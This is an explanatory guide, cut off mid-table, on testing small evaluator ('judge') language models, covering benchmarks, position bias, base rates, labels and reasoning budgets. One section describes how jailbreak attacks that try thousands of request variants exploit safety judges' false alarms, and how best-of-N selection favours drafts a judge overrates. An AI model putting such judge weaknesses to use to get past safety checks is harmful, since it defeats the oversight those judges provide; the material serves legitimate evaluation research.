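# How to Measure the Reliability of Small Evaluator Models

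## What small evaluator models are and what reliability means for them

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, filter training data and choose the best of several drafts. A small judge is one that can run cheaply at scale or on local hardware, usually with no more than about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Judges can go wrong in several largely unrelated ways, so testing their reliability takes more than a single score.

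Developers use language models to grade other models because many outputs have no answer key. For example, one question in MT-Bench, an early chatbot test, asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii. No simple program can grade the result, and older automatic metrics, which count the words a reply shares with a reference text, are little use because good replies vary so widely. People can grade it, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The practice spread fast, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

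### Why people choose small judges

The obvious reason is money. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, write the bill for a hosted judge as

total cost = N × (α × prompt tokens + β × reply tokens)

where N is the number of judgments, tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and α and β are the prices per token. N is the term that hurts, because every new version of the model under test brings a fresh pile of outputs to grade. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, which makes $12,000 per million.

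Laddha and colleagues add three more reasons: privacy, since text sent to a hosted judge leaves the local network; speed; and vendors' silent changes to hosted models. For anyone who tests judges, the silent changes matter most, because a test result describes only one set of weights. If the vendor swaps the weights, the result no longer applies, possibly without anyone noticing, whereas a model file on a local disk stays as it was when it was tested.

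### Four kinds of judge

The simplest small judge is a general chat model with a grading prompt. Laddha and colleagues tested sixteen of these, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none specially trained for grading. The judge writes text, and a program has to extract the verdict from it. Extraction can fail. When the smallest Llama model was limited to ten tokens per reply, about 6% of its replies contained no usable verdict.

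Other developers fine-tune a model to judge by continuing its training on examples of grading. JudgeLM (7 to 33 billion parameters) and Prometheus 2 (a 7-billion model and a larger one) are the best-known cases. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, trained a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on expert scores for answers to 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service. It runs on a single consumer graphics card. Its agreement with the human raters was 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.25 for the best of the OpenAI models they tried. That gap probably overstates the small model's advantage, because Wang and Lee made reworded copies of their items before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test set may well contain near-duplicates of training items.

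A reward model outputs a single number instead of text. Developers build reward models to help train chatbots, but anyone can use one as a judge by scoring two responses and choosing the one with the higher score. Most reward models score each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect the scores. Some, such as PairRM, compare the two responses directly. Neither of the reward models that Li and colleagues tested accepts written grading instructions, which limits their use when the criteria change from task to task.

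Decision models are the newest kind of small evaluator model. The company TypeSafe AI released Jev on 14 September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by the company's founder, presents it as the first "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that takes a text, a question and a list of allowed options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating any text.

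An ordinary language model can already do something close to this. Before it writes its first word, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, keep only the tokens that label the allowed options and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.40 and "B" 0.10, dividing both by their sum, 0.50, yields 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. Duan and colleagues then train the model so that this immediate answer matches the one it would have reached after reasoning at length. Earlier versions of the idea include classifiers from 2019 that tested whether a text implied the description of a label, but the field has grown rapidly since September, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a community index of more than 170 decision models.

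Most decision models are ordinary language models with further training, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). They differ in quality. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found that the best of fourteen was 18 points more accurate than the worst on one benchmark. They share a price structure, because a decision model writes no reply and so the second term of the cost formula disappears. Li and colleagues paid $0.044 per 1,000 judgments for Jev. Their median wait was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 for GPT-6 Astra. Jev offers the savings and speed of a small judge, but it runs only on TypeSafe's servers, so it lacks the privacy and fixed weights. Anyone who needs those has to use a decision model with downloadable weights.

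### What counts as small

Laddha and colleagues draw the line between small and large models at 14 billion parameters, as does *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). This cutoff is a convention, and some models don't fit neatly on either side. *JudgeBoard* classes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as large, although it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it runs quickly but still needs a lot of memory. Open-weight decision models range from Laya, with 421 million parameters, to several with 27 billion.

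The cheap tiers of closed models are harder to classify by size, because their vendors generally publish prices but not parameter counts. Price is a poor proxy for size. In the list that Norman and colleagues compiled in April 2026, an open model with 8 billion parameters cost $0.20 per million input tokens, while an open model with 120 billion cost $0.15, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini. Subramanian could not establish which tier of GPT-5.6 had answered the requests, because the service did not state it. Laddha and colleagues exclude closed models from the small category. It is safer to call these models low-cost judges and claim nothing about their size, and the same goes for Jev.

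### One item, judged two ways

Lukassen and colleagues illustrate judging errors with a toy dispute over whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. If one response chooses 3.8 and another chooses 3.11, a judge can evaluate them in either of the two standard ways. In pairwise judging, the judge receives both responses and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it receives one response and gives it a score or a right/wrong verdict.

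| Form | What the judge receives | Allowed verdicts | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | The question; A: "3.8 is larger"; B: "3.11 is larger" | A, B or tie | A |
| Pairwise, order swapped | The question; A: "3.11 is larger"; B: "3.8 is larger" | A, B or tie | B |
| Pointwise | The question; "3.8 is larger" | Right or wrong | Right |
| Pointwise | The question; "3.11 is larger" | Right or wrong | Wrong |

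Both forms have drawbacks. Comparing 20 chatbots pairwise takes 190 comparisons per question, while grading them pointwise takes 20 verdicts. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether the winner is good, since comparing two wrong answers still produces a winner or a tie. Zheng and colleagues warn that a pointwise judge may miss small differences between two responses, and that its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. The question types in TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev cover both forms: "Choice" picks from a list of options, "Score" rates a text on a scale, and "Noul" returns the probability that a statement is true.

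### Accuracy, reference labels and reference answers

The last column of the table holds the reference labels, which are the verdicts a tester checks the judge against. Each label comes either from people or from a known correct answer. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label.

A reference answer is a correct answer ("3.8") that the tester may put into the prompt to help the judge grade, unlike the reference label, which the judge never receives. Grading with a reference answer is a very different task from grading without one. Laddha and colleagues supply a reference answer, and their best judge, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, reached 89.6% accuracy over eight benchmarks. Bi and colleagues, who don't supply one, report between 67% and 71% for Phi-4 on three areas of competition mathematics. These figures do not measure the same skill,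 though the missing reference answer may not explain the whole gap because the questions differ as well.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers being judged. Bi and colleagues selected equal numbers of each, and on the algebra questions a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Its detection rate, the share of wrong answers that it called wrong, was only 3.2%. It scored about half by calling almost every answer right, and it would have scored higher the same way if more of the answers had been right. For example, one of the two models whose answers Laddha and colleagues had graded solved 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions, so a judge that approved every one of those answers would score about 95%.

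### The questions a benchmark has to answer

A tester has to check several things separately. The most basic are whether the judge agrees with people and whether it agrees with the truth, which differ because people often prefer a wrong answer. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the reference labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

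Testers also check whether the judge returns the same verdict when given the same input again. A related test changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the responses, their length, or an irrelevant note that one response's author loves pasta, and counts how many verdicts change. Fairness needs separate tests because an overall average can hide uneven treatment. For example, a judge may grade well in English but badly in another language, or mark a response down after a note that its author is a refugee. If the judge outputs a confidence score, a tester can compare it with how often the judge is right, to see whether the score can be used to pick out doubtful cases for a person or a stronger model.

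Few studies cover the whole list. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, treats reliability as a combination of accuracy, agreement, bias tests, shared errors and record-keeping, and lists confidence and domain-specific performance among the things it leaves out.

### A judge that always picks the first response

"Reliability" in that broad sense means roughly whether anyone can trust the judge. Measurement theory uses the word more narrowly, to mean that an instrument gives stable results. It calls an instrument valid if it measures the right thing. *LLJ Cards* (2026) describes validity as whether the scores can be meaningfully interpreted as readings of the concept they are meant to assess. An instrument can easily be reliable without being valid, or valid without being reliable.

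Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a judge agrees with itself on the same input. A pairwise judge that always picks the first response has perfect test-retest reliability, but if the better response comes first in 50 of 100 pairs, its accuracy is 50%, which random guessing would match on average. If the two responses in every pair are swapped, the judge still picks the first one, which is now the other response, so its flip rate is 100%.

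A judge that always picks the first response will score 100% on a test where the better response always comes first. Lukassen and colleagues found this flaw throughout the data of CALM, a benchmark for judge biases, and Norman and colleagues describe it in RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs. Both teams had to shuffle the order of the responses before they could use the items.

Real judges can favour an answer because of its position. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave Claude-v1 pairs of very similar answers, and it favoured the first in 75% of cases, though people might have struggled to separate some of those pairs too. Qwen 3 8B, a small judge already in production use, is a more worrying case. Norman and colleagues found that one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, when each should have won half. This bias was not apparent from the judge's test-retest reliability,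 which was above 0.95 (where 1 is perfect), or from its raw agreement with people, which was 81% on the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference.

Stability still matters because instability limits accuracy. If a judge choosing between two options gives different verdicts on 20% of items when run twice, one of the two verdicts on each of those items must be wrong, so its average accuracy over the two runs cannot exceed 90%.

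Swapping the responses catches a judge that always picks the first, but not a pointwise judge that calls every answer right. The pointwise judge passes every stability test, because its verdict stays the same when an item is repeated, reworded or reformatted. To catch such judges, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmless edit with a small edit that changes the correct verdict, and requires the judge's verdict to change with it. The paper tested seven judges on deciding whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Their verdicts held steady under 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Overclaiming is one narrow task, and the figures may be quite different for others. The reasoning behind the test applies to any judge, though, so test items must include wrong answers that differ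 only slightly from right ones.

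## Choosing test items: what existing judge benchmarks contain and miss

Testing a judge requires questions, responses to them and reference labels. Most testers start with public benchmarks because they supply all three, but the choice of benchmark strongly affects the result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, for example, Qwen3-1.7B, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, matched the reference label on 77.9% of the pairs in the PandaLM benchmark but on only 46.3% of those in LLMBar, where random guessing would score about 50%.

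### The general benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the label records | Format | Size | Score from guessing | Headline metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An expert's preference between two chatbot replies | Pair; verdict A, B or tie | 2,391 comparisons | 50% without ties, about 33% with them | Agreement with the human label, without ties |
| LLMBar | The better response, in adversarial pairs | Pair | 419 pairs | 50% | Accuracy |
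| RewardBench | The "chosen" response over the "rejected" one | Pair | 2,981 pairs | 50% | Accuracy |
| RewardBench 2 | The one "chosen" response among four | Pick the best of four, plus a subset about ties | 1,865 cases | 25% outside the ties subset | Accuracy |
| JudgeBench | The objectively correct response | Pair, judged in both orders | 350 pairs | 50% | Accuracy |

The counts for MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench are those Norman and colleagues used. The RewardBench 2 counts come from *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on written guidance for judges.

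The second column matters most. MT-Bench labels suit a tester who wants to know whether people would like a chatbot's replies, but a judge that prefers the same wrong answer as people do gets credit for the mistake. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) avoids this by converting existing datasets of difficult questions into pairs of responses, with labels that mark the objectively correct one. This restricts it to knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so a good score is not evidence that a judge can tell a warm letter of condolence from a stiff one.

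The guessing column matters whenever someone puts scores from two benchmarks side by side. A score of 60% is only a little better than guessing on pairs, but far better than guessing with four responses. Suppose a judge ranks the best response above any single rival 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would rank that response above all three rivals in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of cases. (Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher.)

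Two studies that name the same benchmark may have used different items. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out the ties subset of RewardBench 2, which reduces the 1,865 cases to 1,763, and reserves 500 of those for developing its guidance. *When the Judge Changes* drops the PandaLM pairs that most annotators considered ties, and the usual MT-Bench figure also ignores ties. Without ties, the test doesn't penalize a judge for always picking a winner.

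A benchmark score is most useful if it predicts how well the judge will do a job. *RewardBench* (2024) ranks reward models and chat models in a single table, but a high rank doesn't by itself show that a judge will be useful. *RM-Bench* (2024), a reward-model benchmark that concentrates on subtle differences and style, tests whether its scores predict performance in best-of-N selection, where one model writes N drafts and the judge picks the one to keep. Reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench tended to pick better drafts when a 13-billion-parameter model wrote answers to coding and mathematics problems. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds a similar link for best-of-N, but reports that accuracy on a general benchmark is not enough to choose a reward model for training a chatbot, where the details of the training setup also matter.

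A benchmark that no longer separates the largest models can still be a good test of small ones. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. By spring 2026 Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves little room to separate the best models. Models that a well-equipped office could run are catching up. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two JudgeBench scores for Gemma-4-31B, 88.3 and 77.3. Small judges still have much more room to improve, with Qwen 3 8B scoring 64.5% in Norman and colleagues' test. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports similar scores, 59% to 64%, for reward models in the original study.

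### The same judges in a different order

Norman and colleagues have the best evidence on how much the benchmark matters, because they tested the same judges on three. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 general-purpose models from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. One set of runs compared a single verdict per item with the label. Others repeated the items, swapped the order of the responses and checked for a preference for longer replies. The 118 runs produced about 541,000 judgments. They set the temperature (which controls randomness) to 0 and suppressed the models' built-in reasoning as far as each provider allowed, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length. Qwen 3 8B is the only one of the 21 models with a published size under 14 billion parameters.

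The ranks below rest on Cohen's kappa, which is agreement with the labels after subtracting what chance would produce.

| Judge | JudgeBench rank (kappa) | MT-Bench rank (kappa) | RewardBench rank (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (0.841) | 1 (0.511) | 1 (0.898) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 (0.283) | 5 (0.465) | 17 (0.769) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5 (0.715) | 17 (0.430) | 10 (0.834) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19 (0.289) | 18 (0.406) | 21 (0.616) |
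| GPT-4o-mini | 17 (0.325) | 19 (0.396) | 20 (0.622) |
| Gap between best and worst of all 21 | 60.4 points | 13.5 points | 28.1 points |

Llama 3.3 70B drops 15 places in the judge rankings between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14, but its rank table shows 15. Eleven of the 21 judges move by at least four places across the benchmarks.

Part of this movement is an artefact of ranking. All 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, so neighbours in the table differ by less than one point on average. Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax M2.7 are 12 places apart on MT-Bench but differ by only 3.5 points. On JudgeBench, where MiniMax leads, they differ by 43 points. The order in the middle of the MT-Bench table therefore means very little, much less than the JudgeBench order.

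For someone considering a small judge, the score gaps between models matter more than their ranks. Qwen 3 8B trails the leader by 10.5 points on MT-Bench, which a tester might accept for the lower price, but by 58.6 points on JudgeBench.

The published ranks also show which benchmarks duplicate each other. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and either of them. Adding RewardBench to JudgeBench therefore reveals little more about which judge is better, while adding MT-Bench provides different information. These correlations support Norman and colleagues' recommendation to use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.

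The choice of items also affects how much a larger judge seems to be worth. *When the Judge Changes* tested four sizes of Qwen3 on four datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 adversarial pairs | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 1,997 pairs with human votes | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| PandaLM | 894 pairs from many domains | 0.779 | 0.769 |
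| Judge's Verdict | 200 single answers on a three-level scale | 0.595 | 0.530 |

The larger judge is far better on LLMBar, but most of the gain is reached by Qwen3-4B, which scores 0.617. On PandaLM, a model nearly twenty times the size does no better. There is room for improvement on PandaLM, since the best judge in the study scored 0.857. The apparent drop on Judge's Verdict is well within the margin of error for 200 items. Among the steps from one size to the next, only those from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena stood out from noise after correction for the number of comparisons.

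A tester who had only PandaLM would choose the smallest model, but the LLMBar result suggests that this model is easy to fool. These figures come from only one family of models, so the step at 4 billion parameters may not be a general threshold. Still, the disagreement between the datasets is reason enough to include adversarial pairs.

### JudgeBoard: grading without the answer

In all the benchmarks in the first table, the judge chooses between responses. But many small judges evaluate one response at a time (pointwise), and two benchmarks built with small models in mind test this.

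Bi and colleagues built JudgeBoard from public sets of mathematics and science questions. GPT-3.5 acts as the "student" and answers the easier sets, while GPT-4o-mini answers the harder ones. The judge receives the question and the student's answer with its explanation, but no reference answer, and has to finish with "correct" or "wrong". The dataset's answer key supplies the reference label.

Bi and colleagues report overall accuracy, the detection rate and, for some sets, the acceptance rate (the share of right answers that the judge calls right). They also rank the judges by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Two judges "meet" on an item, and if only one of them matches the label, that one wins. Otherwise they draw. If the judges have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected score of the first is

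E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

and after the meeting its rating changes by 10 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Beating a highly rated judge therefore earns more than beating a weak one. Bi and colleagues argue that this gives extra credit for getting the hard items right.

Elo ratings can rank a less accurate judge above a more accurate one. On JudgeBoard's olympiad-level algebra questions, Llama 3.2 3B judged 28% of the answers correctly and Qwen3-4B judged 63% correctly, yet Llama's Elo rating was 1029.9 and Qwen's was 994.8. Direct matches between the two cannot explain this. A judge wins an item when it alone is correct, so if the two met on all 175 items, Qwen would win about 60 more than it lost. Bi and colleagues warn that Elo ratings become unstable when a set has few right answers, and this one had 45 right and 130 wrong. Elo ratings also depend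 on the order of the matches. The acceptance and detection rates are a safer guide for choosing a judge.

Some of JudgeBoard's sets are also tiny. The one drawn from GSM-Plus, a collection of altered school arithmetic problems, has 88 answers, so each counts for more than a percentage point. Qwen3-1.7B scored 66% on it, one point ahead of a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. The wrong answers also come from models that are now old. A judge that catches GPT-3.5's mistakes may well miss those of a stronger model, which are likely to be better disguised.

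### How the share of wrong answers changes the score

A short formula shows how much a pointwise judge's accuracy owes to the mix of right and wrong answers. If w is the share of wrong answers in the test set,

accuracy = (1 − w) × acceptance rate + w × detection rate

Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.6% on JudgeBoard's competition algebra questions while catching only 3.2% of the wrong answers, which implies that it accepted between 98% and 100% of the right ones. At the same rates, it would score about 90% on a set in which nine answers in ten are right, despite missing nearly every error. Its accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.032 = 88.5% if it accepted 98% of the right answers, and 90.3% if it accepted all of them.

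Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best judge on these questions, had a detection rate of 57.0% and accepted right answers about as often as Llama did. With acceptance at 98% for both, the formula gives:

| Share of wrong answers | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5% | 93.9% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 50.6% | 77.5% | 26.9 points |
| 90% | 12.7% | 61.1% | 48.4 points |

The judges are the same in every row. When most answers are right, the better judge catches about 18 times as many errors, but it seems to offer a modest improvement that may not justify its cost.

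A change in the mix can even reverse the ranking. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where right answers were in the majority, Gemma 3 4B accepted 98% of right answers, caught 7% of wrong ones and scored 81% overall. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88%, caught 39% and scored 78%. Setting the two formulas equal,

0.98 × (1 − w) + 0.07 × w = 0.88 × (1 − w) + 0.39 × w

gives w = 0.24. Gemma wins if fewer than about 24% of the answers are wrong, and Llama wins if more are. On a balanced set Llama would lead by 63.5% to 52.5%. With only 28 wrong answers behind the detection rates, the crossing point is rough. Still, a tester who merely swapped the student model for a weaker one could get the opposite recommendation.

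Neither mix is the correct one. A developer who grades a strong chatbot will see few wrong answers in practice, so the 81% may accurately predict how often Gemma's verdicts will be right. But developers usually use a judge to catch those few wrong answers.

### SLMJury: a large test with the answer supplied

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small judges on ten datasets, eight of which require right/wrong verdicts. Two student models, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, answered 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, which gives each judge 64,824 answers to grade. A program assigns the reference labels by extracting each student's final answer and comparing it with the key as a number, a formula or an option letter. No labeling is done by hand, so other teams can reproduce the test exactly.

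The judge also receives the key and is told to ignore the student's reasoning and compare only the final answers. This is useful because two correct answers can look quite different (1/2 and 0.50, say), and a small judge may recognise a match that a crude program misses. JudgeBoard instead asks the judge to decide whether an answer is correct without the key. Both benchmarks draw on GSM-Plus, where Phi-4 scored 97.0% with the key and 62% without it. The student models and the mix of answers also differ, so the key may not account for all 35 points.

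A program that always answered "correct" would score about 68%, based on the students' accuracy on each dataset. Phi-4 had the highest score, 89.55%, while the smallest Qwen3 judge, with very short replies, scored 67.9%, no better than that baseline. Laddha and colleagues report that 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. This implies that Phi-4 accepted about 94% of correct answers and caught about 80% of wrong ones, even though it had the answer key.

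The average also depends on how the datasets are weighted. Each counts in proportion to its size, and two of the eight, GSM-Plus and the sentence-completion set HellaSwag, make up 64% of the items. With this weighting, Qwen3-4B beats Llama 3.1 8B by 87.6% to 86.8% when both give one-word verdicts. If every dataset counted equally, Llama would win by 88.1% to 85.2%, mainly because Qwen3-4B does poorly on WinoGrande, a small set of puzzles about pronouns. Subject matters even more for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 95.9% on mathematics and 58.7% on general reasoning, so testing it on mathematics alone would seriously mislead anyone planning to use it for general reasoning.

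The HellaSwag results look odd because six judges from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when given room to reason. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the dataset demands, but these judges already have the correct option and only need to compare it with the student's. Faulty labels could also explain why such different models scored almost the same. If the program misread the student's choice on a fifth of the items, every careful judge would appear to fail on those items. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program may misclassify a small fraction of mathematical answers because of their formatting. Reading 50 of the disputed HellaSwag items would probably show whether the labels or the judges are wrong.

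The other two datasets use scores from 1 to 5. The first, SummEval, has 1,600 news article summaries with human ratings. For the second, Laddha and colleagues had the two students write new replies in the 80 MT-Bench conversations and used scores from two large models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, as the reference. Results on this second dataset are therefore not comparable with the MT-Bench figures of Norman and colleagues, whose labels come from people. The correlations below measure how closely each judge's ordering of the items matched the reference's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

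| Judge | Rank on right/wrong verdicts | Correlation with people, SummEval | Correlation with large models, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0.520 (1st) | 0.215 (9th) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0.487 (3rd) | 0.550 (2nd) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0.453 (5th) | 0.466 (4th) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 4 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.500 (3rd) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 5 | 0.479 (4th) | 0.570 (1st) |

Phi-4's fall to ninth place is weak evidence for Laddha and colleagues' conclusion that right/wrong verdicts and open-ended scoring draw on different capabilities, though the conclusion may still be true. SummEval is also open-ended, and Phi-4 stays first on it, with human judgments as the reference. Across all 16 judges, accuracy on right/wrong verdicts correlates at 0.84 with performance on SummEval and at 0.61 with performance on MT-Bench.

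Unlike the other tests, the MT-Bench test takes its labels from two large models and measures how closely the judges agree with them. One of the two, Qwen3.5, is from the same family as the Qwen3 judges, which take four of the top seven places. Those judges could rank high because of preferences shared within the family or because they judge well. Publishing the correlations with each large model separately would help distinguish these explanations.

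The comparison also changes how long the judge's reply can be. Phi-4 ranked first on right/wrong verdicts when replies were limited to ten tokens, but the open-ended tests allowed 8,192. With the longer limit, it ranks seventh on right/wrong verdicts, so its drop to ninth on the open-ended tests is small. The sample of 80 conversations is also too small to separate the judges in seventh, eighth and ninth place, whose correlations are 0.274, 0.216 and 0.215.

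### When the judge leaves familiar data

A judge can pass a sound test and still fail on other kinds of material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges that decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Researchers use these judges to measure how often prompts written to get around the chatbot's safeguards, called attacks, succeed. Earlier validation on fixed test sets had found high agreement between the judges and people.

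The study put 100 harmful requests from an established benchmark to four chatbots of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using several attack methods. People then rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. Outside labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a manual review of 90 of their assignments found 95% agreement on harmful or harmless. The study then compared the verdicts of four existing safety judges, one of them a 13-billion-parameter classifier, with these ratings. It used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of chatbot and attack, so guessing would score 50%, and on average the judges did only slightly better.

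According to the study, three changes make the judges less accurate. Attacks can produce garbled text unlike the harmful replies that the judges learned to recognise. Different chatbots write in different styles. Some topics, probably including subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others.

Some attacks unintentionally select for the judge's mistakes, which makes those mistakes matter more. One method tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would look excellent on an ordinary test set. But over 10,000 independent harmless replies, it would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm, which the method would report as a success. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness in everyday use, because a larger pool of drafts is more likely to include one that the judge overrates.

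The coin-flip result covers only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, because having people label every reply would have cost too much. In the study, people rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. One judge had therefore already misclassified every harmless example, so these examples are likely to be hard for other judges too. Accuracy would surely be higher on ordinary traffic, where most replies are plain refusals. But the flagged replies are the ones that matter for comparing attacks, since they make up the reported success rate.

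The study also provides *ReliableBench*, a set of requests that judges handle more consistently. Using it should make the measurements steadier, but it covers only what is easy to judge. Removing confusing items from a tester's own set has the same benefit and drawback.

### Rules for choosing items

1. **Take most items from the judge's future work.** Use outputs from the models that it will grade, on the prompts that users send. Public benchmarks are useful for comparing candidates, but their items may have been in a judge's training data, and their responses often come from old models. If the judge will pick from many drafts, test it on the drafts that it picks. Collect new items when the model under test changes.

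2. **Decide whether the labels should record preference or correctness.** If both matter, use a set of each kind. JudgeBench with MT-Bench is a better pair than JudgeBench with RewardBench.

3. **Copy the form of the task.** A judge that will pass or fail single answers needs single answers in its test, and it should have a reference answer only if it will have one in use.

4. **Include about as many wrong answers as right ones, and report the acceptance and detection rates separately.** The formula above then gives the expected accuracy for any mix, so an even split in the test does no harm when wrong answers are rare in practice. A natural sample with 5% wrong answers would need 2,000 items to supply 100 of them.

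5. **Make some of the wrong answers hard to spot.** Change one step in a correct solution, or one figure in an accurate summary. Keep the ties and the close calls if the judge will meet them.

6. **Print the score of a judge that does nothing.** For pointwise items this is a program that always answers "right", and for pairs one that always picks the first response. SLMJury's 89.55% reads differently beside 68%.

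7. **Keep other models away from the labels where possible.** If a model has to supply them, choose one from a different family than the judges, and have people check a sample. Where several good judges all reject the same label, read the item before blaming the judges.

8. **Don't let a judge choose the items.** If the budget allows people to label only what an automatic judge has flagged, set aside part of it for a random sample of what that judge let through. Otherwise the test will contain none of the errors that it missed.

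## Fixing the judge's prompt, reasoning budget, output format and votes

A judge's test score depends on the model, its prompt, the decoding settings (such as temperature and the limit on reply length), the parser (the program that extracts the verdict from the reply) and any rule for combining votes. Changing any of the others can move the score as much as changing the model. Laddha and colleagues tested most of their judges with a limit of ten tokens and again with 8,192, using a prompt suited to each limit. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.5% with the short limit and 86.6% with the long one.

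A tester has to fix the judge's prompt, reasoning budget, output format and number of votes before the test, and rerun the test after changing any of them. It makes sense to try several setups first, but on items outside the test, because the best of ten scores on the test items would be partly luck.

### How long the judge should reason

Published results on reasoning seem to conflict. Laddha and colleagues ran 13 judges with both a ten-token limit and a long one. They did not do this with three others, which always reason first and would have used up ten tokens before reaching a verdict. Eight of the 13 were more accurate with ten tokens on mathematics, while eight were more accurate with the long limit on general reasoning. With the long limit, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 91.6% on GSM-Plus (mathematics) but rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande (general reasoning).

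Laddha and colleagues examined the errors in the long replies of Qwen2.5-3B, which lost more than 10 points on GSM-Plus. The new errors were mostly on student solutions with partly sound reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the student's steps, rated them plausible and overlooked the wrong answer.

They conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the type of task, not the judge's ability. Their results suggest that size matters too. The only judges that gained from reasoning on mathematics were five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The loss among the best judges also comes mainly from one dataset, GSM-Plus. Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B lost between 4 and 7 points on it, but less than 1 point on MATH, a set of competition problems. The cause may be something about the altered problems in GSM-Plus rather than mathematics in general.

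In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen3 models judge RewardBench pairs in both orders, with thinking mode on and off. Averaged over the benchmark's four categories, thinking added 10 to 11 points for each model. But the smallest model gained only on the easier chat pairs and the reasoning pairs. On the hard chat and safety pairs, it stayed below 50% even with thinking, which is too low to be usable.

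Subramanian found an even larger effect. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it had to answer immediately and 84.0% when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens. The higher score is about the same as the 84.4% GPT-5.6 scored without reasoning.

| Study | Correct answer in the prompt? | Judges | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues, mathematics | Yes, with a worked solution | 13, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 8 lose accuracy, 5 gain |
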